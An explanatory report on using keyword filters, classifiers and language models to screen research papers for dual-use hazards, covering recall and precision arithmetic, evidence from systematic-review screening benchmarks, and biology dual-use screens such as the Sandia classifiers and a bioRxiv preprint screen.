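# Automated screening of research papers for dual-use AI work, and the papers it misses

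## What literature triage is and how its mistakes are counted

Literature triage is the sorting of a large set of research papers to select some for closer review. People use it when they have far more papers than their experts can read. Language models can now read thousands of papers cheaply, which has made triage a practical way to look for dual-use research, meaning work that has a legitimate purpose but produces results someone could also use to cause serious harm.

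People screen AI papers, among others, and increasingly use AI models to do it. Few people have measured how well any screen finds hazardous AI papers. Most measured results come from related tasks, such as sorting biology preprints or finding relevant documents in a lawsuit, and a figure from one task can be far off for another.

### Who screens papers, and for what

Preprint servers post papers before peer review, so a check at submission is their only chance to hold back a hazardous paper. Researchers have run a dual-use screen on papers from bioRxiv, a large biology preprint server. Journals have more time and can ask specialists to review a paper. Some machine-learning conferences let reviewers flag a submission for ethical problems.

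Funders screen research earliest, before the work is done. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists applying for federal money to attest in writing whether their proposal meets the official definition of dangerous research. The funding agency reviews these attestations and looks for cases that applicants did not declare. An independent board may also audit up to 25% of the negative attestations each year, chosen at random. The audit matters because any missed cases are among the proposals that nobody flagged. For journals, the policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review of manuscripts on such research.

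Policy analysts screen papers to learn how much work of some kind exists and who is doing it. AI developers screen them to keep hazardous documents out of a model's training data. Neither group decides whether a paper may be published. The consequences of missing a paper depend on the purpose of the screening. An analyst who misses a tenth of the papers at random still has a usable picture of the field, but a preprint server that posts one dangerous protocol cannot undo the release.

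Some screens look for hazardous papers, and others look for safety-relevant papers, which bear on making AI systems safe. A paper on a model that designs toxins may be only hazardous, a paper on detecting deception in chatbots may be only safety-relevant, and a paper that shows how to strip the safeguards from a model could easily be both. A screen that is good at finding safety-relevant papers may be poor at finding hazardous ones, so its score on one target is weak evidence of how it would score on the other.

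### What "dual-use" means for AI research

The term "dual-use" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s wanted to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. In arms control and export control, the term still usually means technology with both civilian and military uses. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) applies roughly this sense to Estonian research funding. It scores texts by how close their meaning is to dual-use technology, and reports a rise after 2014. A screen built that way would presumably flag a paper on drone navigation and miss one on a method for mass-producing disinformation.

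Language researchers also disagree among themselves about what "dual use" means. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) quotes one definition that covers only intentional, harmful reuse, then adopts a broader one and counts unintended consequences among the problems.

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) make the fullest attempt to define "dual use" for language models. They start from the objection that "usable for good or bad" covers even a kitchen knife. To narrow the term, they consider requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, then borrow from biology the framework of dual use research of concern (DURC), the US policy category for life-science work with high potential for misuse. Their definition, which goes back to a 2004 National Research Council report, covers research that could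 reasonably lead to knowledge or products that someone could divert directly, or that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. They point out that this wording doesn't restrict the definition to biology.

A US biosecurity advisory board turned the definition into seven categories of experiment, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrite each of them for language models.

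| Category in biology | Counterpart for language models, after Grinbaum and Adomaitis |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | More persuasive disinformation, deepfakes, stronger cyberattacks |
| Defeats immunity or vaccines | Generated content outruns watermarks, fact-checking and moderation |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Unpredictable behaviour with no robust means of control |
| Spreads or survives more easily | Disguised malicious code or text, produced faster than people can control |
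| Infects new hosts | Low cost, so that more people can misuse the technology |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Dependence on models and loss of trust in information |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | New kinds of harm, automated phishing and malicious code |

The bird-flu variants that set off the argument over gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) did not exist in nature. This is the reply to the objection that pathogens exist in nature and AI systems do not.

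The proposal makes sense as a way to raise the political profile of AI risk, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that much of its value is symbolic. It is of little use for sorting papers, because the right-hand column describes what language models in general can do, and they conclude that research on language models and generative AI as a whole can count as DURC. If every paper in the field is flagged, someone still has to decide which language-model papers add enough to the danger to deserve a second look. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also note that DURC rules work mainly through government grants, while private companies fund much of the leading AI work.

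Biology has had more concrete criteria for screening than AI. An information sheet on the 2024 US policy, the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*, describes the policy's main category as work that involves one of more than 80 listed agents and toxins and that leads, or could reasonably lead, to one of nine listed experimental outcomes. Applying the policy still took judgment, because its general definition of DURC, which Texas Tech University reproduces, also requires that someone could misapply the results with little or no modification. But checking for a listed agent was a clear first step, and a computer can do that by searching for names.

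That changed in July 2026, when a new policy replaced the 2024 one. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach centred on the consequences of the research. Work on any biological agent now falls into the dangerous category if it involves one of seven outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences for society. Separate federal rules on select agents and on exports still use lists. The contrast with AI is therefore smaller than it was, but AI research still has no accepted equivalent of biology's named organisms or its settled set of worrying outcomes. The policy also doesn't restrict most AI work in biology, because it allows purely computational research, including building models, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

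### Three kinds of screen

A keyword filter keeps every paper that contains certain words or combinations of words and drops the rest. It is easy to run and anyone can inspect it, but it misses relevant papers that use other words. In a classic 1985 test, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the files of a case about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, report that the searchers had found 20% on average, even though 79% of what they retrieved was relevant. In later tests, legal search terms found an average of 57% of the relevant documents in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. Scientific prose has a more standard vocabulary than office files, so keyword filters may find a larger share of relevant papers. The searchers'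 overconfidence is more worrying, because people who see mostly relevant results can easily assume that they have found most of the relevant documents.

A trained classifier learns from documents that people have labelled. Software breaks each document into features, such as words and phrases, and fits a model that predicts the label from them. Logistic regression, one common method, estimates how well each feature separates relevant from irrelevant documents and combines the estimates into a probability that the document is relevant. The operator then picks a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more relevant documents but also more irrelevant ones. Finding enough hazardous papers to learn from is difficult. If one paper in 500 is hazardous, a random training set of 1,000 papers will contain about two. Grossman and Cormack favour continuous active learning, in which people label the documents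 that the model ranks highest, the model retrains on those labels, and the cycle repeats until the top of the ranking contains almost no relevant documents.

A prompted language model screens papers by following written instructions. The operator describes what counts as hazardous, supplies a title and abstract or the full text, and asks for a yes or no, a score or an explanation. The model can recognize a hazard described in unfamiliar terms, and the operator can change the target by rewriting the prompt. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't need labelled papers before screening starts, so an operator can screen a whole archive without knowing how many papers the model missed. Measuring that requires reference labels, which are expert judgments used to score the screen.

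Many screens combine these methods. A two-stage screen first applies a filter that needs little compute, often a keyword search, and a model then reads only the papers that pass.

All of these methods work on text, so they are vulnerable to framing, meaning how a paper describes its purpose, subjects and risks, as distinct from what its methods do. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus added a statement late in revision that the fundamental purpose of the work was to protect public health. This didn't change the virus, but it could well sway a reader or a model that looks at stated aims. AI papers often don't mention their risks at all. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that only 57% acknowledged their dual-use potential. A filter that relies on authors mentioning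 misuse would do badly on the rest, though one that looks for hacking vocabulary might find them easily.

### The four counts and the ratios

Every screened paper falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) deserved a flag and got one. A false positive (FP) got a flag it did not deserve. A false negative (FN), or miss, deserved a flag and did not get one. A true negative (TN) neither deserved a flag nor got one. The measures are ratios of these counts:

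- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the papers deserving a flag that got one.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged papers that deserved it.
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all papers that deserve a flag.
- Elusion rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of unflagged papers that deserved a flag.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless papers that got a flag anyway.

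Elusion is the least familiar of these. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) note in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that it has mostly been used in law, where one side in a case wants to know what the other side's search missed.

In an invented example where hazardous papers are rare, a screen with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks 10,000 papers, of which 20 are hazardous. It flags 18 of the 20 hazardous papers and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones.

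| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 499 | 517 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,481 | 9,483 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision is 18/517, or about 3.5%. Whether such a low figure is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. An expert who reads the flagged papers will find about one hazardous paper in every 29, compared with one in 500 without the screen, and 517 papers is a manageable number to read. If a flag meant automatic rejection, the screen would wrongly reject 499 papers to stop 18.

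Accuracy, the share of all papers sorted correctly, is close to useless here. The screen sorts 9,499 of 10,000 papers correctly, or 95%, but a screen that flagged nothing would reach 99.8%.

The elusion rate is 2/9,483, about 0.02%. Because hazardous papers are rare, the rate would be low even if the screen had missed all of them, since it could not be much higher than their share of the whole set. Recall depends instead on how the number of hazardous papers missed compares with the number found.

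### Why spot checks rarely find the misses

Reading a random sample of the unflagged papers can reveal misses, but when misses are rare the sample must be large. If an expert reads 500 of the 9,483, the chance of finding at least one of the two missed papers is 1 − (8,983/9,483) × (8,982/9,482), or about 10%. An audit of 25% of the unflagged papers, the most that the US policy allows for negative attestations in a year, would have about a 44% chance. To reach 95%, the expert would have to read about 7,400 papers, so the screen would save little work.

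If a random sample of n unflagged papers contains no misses, the elusion rate could still be up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three. If a share p of the unflagged papers are misses, the chance of drawing n papers without finding one is about (1 − p)^n, and setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for drug trials with more than 30 patients, as a warning against taking "no serious side effects seen" to mean "safe".

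For 500 clean papers the limit is 0.6%, which allows up to 57 misses among 9,483 papers. If the screen had found 18 hazardous papers and missed 57, its recall would be 24%. A clean sample of 500 is therefore consistent with recall anywhere from 24% to 100%.

All this assumes that the expert recognises a hazardous paper when they read it. Grossman and Cormack cite studies of legal document review in which human reviewers found, on average, 59% and 50% of the relevant documents. A tired or hurried checker could read a sample containing both of the missed papers and still report that it has no hazardous ones.

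Measuring recall directly requires finding enough hazardous papers to see what share the screen caught, and random sampling finds them slowly. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) puts the average sample at about 38,500 documents when 1% are relevant, and the required size is inversely proportional to prevalence. That sample would contain about 385 relevant documents, the usual number for a margin of five percentage points. At the example's prevalence of 0.2%, finding that many would take a sample of 192,500 papers. Even knowing all 20 hazardous papers would give only a rough estimate of how the screen would do on next year's papers, because catching 18 of 20 is compatible with a long-run recall anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

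It also matters when people look at the sample. Lewis and colleagues examine the common practice in legal review of reading ranked documents until the estimated recall reaches the target. The estimate fluctuates as the work goes on, and stopping the first time it reaches the target tends to catch it when it is too high. In their simple example, every document is relevant and the target is 50%. With a sample of n documents from a collection of N, the expected recall at the stopping point is ½ × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N. For a sample of ten from a large collection, that is about 45%. People who rewrite a prompt until it scores 90% on their test papers should likewise expect a lower score on new ones. The usual remedy is to set aside a second set of labelled papers until the end.

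### Recall across several stages

When a second stage receives only what the first stage keeps, their recalls multiply. A keyword filter with 95% recall followed by a model with 90% recall gives a combined recall of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The model cannot recover the 5% of relevant papers that the filter dropped.

Losses compound when documents pass through several screening steps. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search, a classifier and a human reviewer used in sequence. If each has 70% recall, the whole chain has 34%. At 85% each, the chain reaches 61%, or 72% without the keyword step. For this reason, they advise against using keywords before a classifier unless cost makes it necessary. In that case, they suggest very broad keywords, which let through more irrelevant documents but lose fewer relevant ones.

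The multiplication holds only if the second figure describes the papers that the first stage kept. Those papers may well be easier to identify. If a paper names a dangerous pathogen in its abstract, it will pass the keyword filter and the model will probably flag it too, so the model may have 90% recall on such papers and much lower recall on the ones the filter removed. Reporting only the second stage's 90% would be a serious mistake. A US court made a similar one in litigation over hip implants, when it concluded that a search process had missed a "comparatively modest number of documents". Grossman and Cormack point out that the keyword step alone had an estimated recall of about 60%, so recall for the whole process must have been lower.

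### Recall of what?

Recall is the share of papers deserving a flag that the screen flags, so it can't be calculated until someone decides which papers deserve one. In the invented example, the 20 hazardous papers were given. In practice a panel has to choose them, and a different panel would choose differently. Suppose a second panel takes a broader view and counts 40 hazardous papers, the original 20 plus 20 more, and the screen flagged six of the added papers. Recall drops from 18/20, or 90%, to 24/40, or 60%, even though the screen flagged exactly the same papers.

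The number of misses depends on how dual-use research is defined, as US biology policy shows. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, earlier US guidance told scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". The 2026 policy's definition of research with "the potential" for a dangerous outcome excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. An unflagged experiment of that kind is a miss under the earlier guidance but a correct negative under the 2026 policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who wants stricter controls, said that the ways officials could apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in an article quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected to the breadth of the policy's categories, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut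 down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. Counts of safety-relevant papers also depend on the definition used, because there are competing definitions of AI safety.

Even with agreed written criteria, reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack summarise studies in which two equally competent teams label the same legal documents, and each team marks as relevant no more than about 70% of the documents the other does. A very good review can therefore be expected to score around 70% recall against an independent set of expert labels. Recall scores based on different sets of labels are not comparable, and a screen with 95% recall in one study may be no better than a screen with 70% in another.

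Since expert labels are expensive, it is tempting to run two or three models over the same papers and report how well they agree. Cohen's kappa is the standard measure for two raters. It compares the share of papers on which they agree, p_o, with the share on which they would agree by chance, p_e:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction for chance is important when targets are rare, because two screens that each flag 517 of the 10,000 papers at random will agree on about 90% of them. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of raters, graded scales and missing ratings. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance.

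Neither statistic measures recall, because neither formula includes the correct answers. Suppose two models flag the same ten of the 20 hazardous papers and nothing else. Kappa is a perfect 1, but each model's recall is 50%. If instead each model flags a different ten of the hazardous papers, kappa falls to about zero and each model's recall is still 50%, but anyone who reads everything flagged by either model will find all 20. Models trained on similar text may well miss the same papers, which would make the first case the more realistic worry. High agreement does show that the instructions are clear enough for different models to apply in the same way. To find out what all the models miss, somebody has to read papers that none of them flagged.

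## Screening papers when the right answer is known

Researchers have tested language models most thoroughly as screeners for systematic reviews, which gather all the published studies on a question under rules set in advance. Reviewers have long read thousands of titles and abstracts for these reviews, so a model can be compared with many human decisions. Researchers also want reviewers to find their papers. None of the figures below describes a search for hazardous papers, and such a search would probably do worse.

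### Three topics in materials science

*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 models on three topics: machine learning for concrete, simulations of water and ions moving through nanopores, and lithium extraction with NASICON, a class of ion-conducting materials. For each topic, the team ran a broad keyword search, and its members labelled 200 to 440 of the retrieved papers against written criteria. Each model then received the same criteria, without worked examples, and classified each paper as relevant or irrelevant from its title and abstract. Five of the models were proprietary, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six had open weights.

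The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity (the share of irrelevant papers that the model rejects). The best model scored 0.96 to 0.98 across the three topics, and seven of the 11 models scored above 0.90 on every topic.

A screen that flags nothing gets a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, but a screen that misses relevant papers can get the same score as one that wastes the reader's time on irrelevant ones. A screen that finds 88% of the relevant papers and rejects every irrelevant one scores 0.94, as does a screen that finds every relevant paper and wrongly flags 12% of the irrelevant ones. The difference between these screens would matter a great deal if the relevant papers were dangerous.

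Recall (R) and precision (P) for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models, can be calculated from its published F1 and F2 scores. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which weights precision and recall equally, and F2 is 5PR/(4P + R), which gives more weight to recall. Together, they give 3/R = 5/F2 − 2/F1. For lithium, F1 is 0.93 and F2 is 0.90, so recall is about 88%.

| Topic | Papers retrieved | Flagged by GPT-5.6 Sol | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
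|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for concrete | 14,595 | 4,515 (30.9%) | about 94% | 98–100% | 0.96 |
| Nanopore transport | 11,659 | 293 (2.5%) | about 98% | about 94% | 0.98 |
| Lithium extraction | 2,533 | 15 (0.6%) | about 88% | about 100% | 0.94 |

Recall and precision are measured on the labelled papers, while the flagged share covers every paper the search retrieved. The flagged share depends on the model's own classifications, so it only roughly indicates the true proportion of dual-use papers.

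The lithium result is based on very few relevant papers. Since the model flagged only 15 papers in the whole collection, only two sets of counts fit all the published scores. The model found either seven of eight relevant papers or 14 of 16, with no false alarms in either case. Even the larger count is compatible with a long-run recall from about 62% to 98%.

The people who defined the scope of each topic also labelled the papers, so the labels probably match the criteria better than outsiders' labels would have. Li and colleagues developed their prompts by trial and error and noticed that slight changes in wording could change the results. If they refined the prompts on the labelled papers, the scores will be somewhat higher than the same prompts would get on new papers.

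Li and colleagues calculate from the average time per paper that GPT-5.6 Sol, running 120 requests at once, could screen 10,000 records in about three and a half minutes for $41. A person reading two abstracts a minute would need about 83 hours. At that price, an operator could screen every paper several times with different prompts, so cost is no longer a good reason to put a narrow keyword filter first.

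### Medical reviews

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a test of otto-SR, a screening system built on language models, on 32,357 records from five medical reviews. The system found 96.7% of the relevant records (its recall) and correctly excluded 97.9% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). Graduate-level human researchers found only 81.7% of the relevant records and correctly excluded 98.1% of the irrelevant ones.

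Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, ran a larger test with models from 2024. They repeated the searches behind 23 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews, and got 119,695 records with abstracts. The original reviewers had included only 271 of these (0.2%). With a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, GPT-4o found 90% of the 271 and flagged 5% of the irrelevant records (a specificity of 95%). GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, found all 271 with a similar prompt but flagged 58% of the irrelevant records, so high recall alone is weak evidence that a model is good.

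GPT-4o missed 26 of the 271 studies and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 48. Both models missed 17 of the same studies, compared with about five if their misses had been unrelated. As a result, keeping every record that either model flagged raised recall only to 94%. The overlap is direct evidence that different companies' models tend to miss the same papers, at least in medicine.

### The same models on software engineering reviews

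Results from software engineering are far worse. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, used a benchmark of 34,528 papers from 24 published reviews, with the original reviewers' decisions as labels. On a sample of 1,726 papers, eight models from 2026 missed between 52% and 67% of the relevant ones, while the older GPT-4o missed 36%. The newer models often had higher precision. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 75%, against 51% for GPT-4o, but found only 38% of the relevant papers.

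Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both this study and the materials-science one. Every proprietary model in the materials-science test had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93, which requires a recall of at least about 86%. On the software reviews, Gemini's recall was 39%. Both tests used titles and abstracts and a low reasoning setting, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the criteria and labels.

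Some of the software criteria were hard to apply. A few depended on the publication year or the journal, which an abstract rarely mentions, and others combined several conditions in one sentence. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria for seven of the reviews on which the models had performed poorly, removing what a model couldn't check and clarifying vague terms. The share of relevant papers missed in those reviews fell only from 88% to 83% on average. Perhaps the original reviewers relied on judgments they never wrote down, although errors in the labels would produce the same pattern.

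The models mostly agreed with one another while missing about half of the relevant papers. Their average agreement on the sample was 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but more reliable when categories are rare.

Submitting papers in batches can also change a model's decisions. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, took five reviews from the same benchmark and submitted papers one at a time or in batches of 20. Batching changed between 6% and 27% of Llama 3.3's decisions, depending on the review, and between 1% and 14% of GPT-5-mini's. Telling the models what share of papers was relevant had little effect. If an operator tests a prompt on single papers and then uses batches to save money, the test results may not hold.

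### Which records the models miss

*Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* reports a check of the review's own AI-assisted screening. Two people reread a random 100 of the 339 excluded records and found two that should have been kept. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate, the share of excluded records that should have been kept, runs from 0.2% to 7%, which allows up to 24 misses among the 339. One of the missed records was a trial of diets that used glucose monitoring to measure its results. The people rereading the records also rejected it at first, and changed their minds when they looked again. Papers seem easy for both people and models to overlook when the relevant part is incidental to the main subject.

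In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, an AI platform missed 12 of the 119 abstracts that human reviewers had included. The reviewers had disagreed with each other about only two of the 12, which suggests that most of the misses were not borderline papers. Some apparent misses, however, are errors in the human labels. The team behind *ReviewGenie*, another automated screening system, re-examined 24 abstracts that people had included and the system had excluded, and concluded that the system was right every time. They did this blind, but they were judging their own system.

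The recall figures leave out other losses. Sanghera and colleagues dropped 8,604 records from their test, nearly 7% of the total, because they had no abstract. In most of these studies, the model screened only records that a keyword search had already retrieved, so the figures measure only the second stage of screening.

Cochrane and three similar organisations that publish systematic reviews allow this use of AI, with conditions, in their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025). Review authors must show that AI won't compromise the rigour of the review, keep human oversight, report any AI use that makes or suggests judgments, and justify the tool for their particular review, if necessary by piloting it first. The statement sets no minimum recall. It notes that a single human screener has an estimated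 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and suggests using AI as a second reviewer. This is much safer than using AI as the only filter, provided that either reviewer can keep a paper in.

### A good screen and a rare target

Suppose a screen has 97% recall and 97% specificity, about what otto-SR achieved. If p is the prevalence, its precision is:

precision = 0.97p / (0.97p + 0.03(1 − p))

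The table applies this to 200,000 papers.

| Prevalence | Targets | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 9,700 | 300 | 5,700 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 970 | 30 | 5,970 | 14% |
| 0.05% | 100 | 97 | 3 | 5,997 | 1.6% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the papers are irrelevant in every row. When 5% of the papers are targets, more than half of the flagged papers are targets. At 0.05%, a reviewer has to read about 63 flagged papers to find each target, and may start skimming.

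GPT-4o's results on the medical reviews show the same effect in practice. Sanghera and colleagues first tried the model on 800 records, about a third of them relevant, and its precision was 82%. On the full set, its recall was almost unchanged, but it wrongly flagged roughly 6,000 records and its precision fell to 3.8%. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a record counted as relevant only if the reviewers included it after reading the full text. By that standard, the Cochrane reviewers' own precision at the abstract stage was only 23.5%.

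The nanopore result in materials science may have the same weakness. Judging by the published scores, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged very roughly 2% of the irrelevant papers in the labelled set. At that rate, over 200 of the 293 papers it flagged in the whole collection would be wrong flags. The true rate could well be lower, but the 94% precision measured on the labelled papers is not a safe estimate of its precision on the rest.

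At a prevalence of 0.05%, a screen with 97% recall can reach even 50% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about one in 2,000 irrelevant papers. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a low error rate would take about 6,000 irrelevant papers without a single wrong flag. A test set of a few hundred papers is far too small to distinguish a screen that accurate from one that would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

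### What is different about hazardous papers

People running these reviews could write their criteria in advance, and many of the criteria were about a paper's subject. It is usually clear whether a paper is about extracting lithium with a particular class of materials. Whether someone could use its results to cause serious harm depends on things outside the paper, such as what is already public and what skills a misuser would need. In the software reviews, models agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper's topic was the quality of code comments (0.97 on Gwet's AC1). Agreement dropped to 0.26 on a criterion that excluded papers for mentioning a subject only in the introduction, and applying a hazard criterion takes at least as much judgment.

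Relevance was also often visible in the abstract. Li and colleagues had to change their method because they wanted papers with density measurements for silicate glass, which often appear only in tables or figures. They used abstracts just to find papers on silicate glass, then had the model read the full texts. This turned up 205 papers, compared with 48 from the same publisher in an earlier dataset compiled by hand. The step that makes a method dangerous may likewise appear only in the methods section, an appendix or the code. Unlike glass researchers, who have no reason to hide their data, people doing hazardous work may prefer to describe it in terms that attract less scrutiny.

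Reviewers also disagree about labels, even for medical abstracts. In the test where the AI platform missed 12 abstracts, the reviewers had disagreed on 22 of the 160, and another researcher had to decide. But they could check the written criteria and, if necessary, the full paper. Experts have a harder time resolving disagreements about whether a paper is hazardous, because a dangerous result may go unused for years, so the absence of harm so far doesn't show that the paper was safe.

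## Flagging dual-use biology papers

Biology has the most direct evidence on screening for hazardous papers, and most of it comes from two projects. In 2019, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Illinois trained classifiers on 272 abstracts that an expert had labelled for dual-use concern. In 2026, another team put 52,713 biology preprints through a keyword filter and had a language model score some of the papers that passed. This screen covered almost 200 times as many papers as the Sandia project, but nobody has compared its flags with expert judgments on a large scale.

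### The Sandia and Illinois classifiers

In 2019, journals and funders relied on people to spot material that someone could misuse. In *Automated Recognition of Dual Use Publications*, Caswell, Ting and colleagues (2019) tried to build software that would reduce the reading by recommending papers for expert review. They used abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. An expert had sorted the abstracts into "not DURC", "potential DURC" and "DURC" (dual use research of concern). The team merged the last two groups, so the software only had to separate papers of no concern from papers of at least potential concern.

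The team turned each title and abstract into a set of word weights with a standard formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

tfidf(t, d, D) = tf(t, d) × idf(t, D)

Here tf(t, d) is how often the term t appears in document d, and idf(t, D) gets smaller as more documents in the collection D contain the term. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in one abstract and rare in the others. The formula ignores word order, so "the drug defeats the virus" and "the virus defeats the drug" get the same weights.

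Caswell and colleagues then compared four common classifiers:

- A linear support vector classifier looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups.
- K-nearest neighbours gives an abstract the majority label of the 15 abstracts most similar to it.
- Naive Bayes estimates the probability of each label from the words, treating every word as independent of the others.
- A random forest takes a vote among many small decision trees, in this case 100.

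The support vector classifier and the random forest weighted an error on a dual-use paper three times as heavily as an error on a harmless one, which favours recall over precision.

The team tested the classifiers with five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the abstracts and testing on the rest in each round. The support vector classifier and the random forest both detected about 90% of the dual-use papers. The false-positive rate fell below 30% after the team compressed the word weights into two dimensions, which helped the random forest most.

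A screening tool with a 30% false-positive rate might be good enough for a journal. If the journal received 300 manuscripts a year, nearly all harmless, its experts would have to read about 90 of them. Screening would be much harder for a preprint server with 52,713 preprints, because its experts would have to read nearly 16,000.

### Taking away the expert's keywords

The expert had also supplied a list of words associated with dual-use research. Caswell and colleagues trained the classifiers on the full text, on the text with the listed words deleted, and on the listed words alone. If the list captured what made a paper worrying, classifiers trained on the listed words alone should have performed nearly as well as those trained on the full text.

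The team concluded that the unlisted words were critical to performance. On a poster about the same project, Caswell and colleagues add that the classifiers needed them to reach the highest detection rate and to keep false positives down.

This may be because the list mixes technical terms with words like "better", "new", "improve", "different" and "stable", which could turn up in almost any biology abstract. Many of the others are verbs for changing something, such as "modify" and "optimize". The expert presumably judged a paper by what its authors were changing and in which organism, which a list of single words can't express.

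This is a good reason not to trust an expert's word list as a filter, but it may not apply to most biosecurity filters, which search for the names of organisms and toxins. Those are much more specific than "improve". The expert also seems to have used the keywords to find the dual-use papers. If so, a dual-use paper with none of the words had little chance of getting into the collection, and the test can't show how many such papers a keyword filter would miss.

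### What 272 abstracts cannot show

More than half of the abstracts came from harmless papers, so at most 135 were of concern. Even with 135, a measured detection rate of 90% would be consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 94%.

That range accounts only for chance in which papers were collected. The team also tested every combination of four classifiers, three versions of the text and five ways of representing the words, 60 in all, on the same 272 abstracts. The best of 60 scores is usually somewhat inflated by luck. Caswell and colleagues said they would need larger and more varied data to know whether the results held elsewhere.

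The labels came from one source, so the classifiers learned to reproduce that source's view of what counts as dual-use, including anything it overlooked. They also learned the vocabulary of the time, so a classifier trained in June 2019 would have had no weight for the name SARS-CoV-2, which did not exist yet.

The collection also had a much higher share of dual-use papers than any archive would. If one paper in 200 needed flagging, a classifier with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 1.5%.

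A later project had a better check for papers it missed. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, looked for experiments that strengthen or weaken a pathogen. This category is related to dual-use research but much wider, since researchers often weaken pathogens to make vaccines. The team wrote 201 rough rules. For example, the word "recombinant" counted in favour of a paper and "human trial" counted against it. The team combined the rules' results into training labels for a neural network, so nobody had to label thousands of papers by hand.

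The team then estimated the network's recall at 80% from a sample of 200 papers labelled by experts, and its precision at 58% from another 1,000. The network had flagged about 7,000 papers, so these estimates imply that it flagged about 4,100 correctly and missed about 1,000 others.

Those figures cover only the 159,227 papers the team had preselected by PubMed subject tag. A relevant paper with the wrong tags never reached the network, so it isn't counted as a miss. Still, Schuerger and colleagues could quantify the misses within their collection, which the bioRxiv team could not.

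### The bioRxiv screen

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened English-language preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They describe the work as ongoing.

| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Preprints collected | 52,713 |
| Kept by the keyword filter | 2,361 (4.5% of those collected) |
| Scored by GPT-4.1 | 1,000, the most recent of those kept |
| Flagged | 232 (23.2% of those scored) |

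The filter searched titles and abstracts for terms from the 2024 US policy and from the control list of the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate their export controls. The team's published keywords are names of organisms, toxins and chemical agents, and their synonyms. The team expected harmless papers, such as a history of an old outbreak, to pass this stage, and used the language model to remove them.

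GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then read each title and abstract and scored the paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria come from the US definition of DURC and describe worrying experimental outcomes. Three concern pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, a separate category in the 2024 policy. The team devised the other five, which it calls governance criteria, to measure how much practical detail a paper provides.

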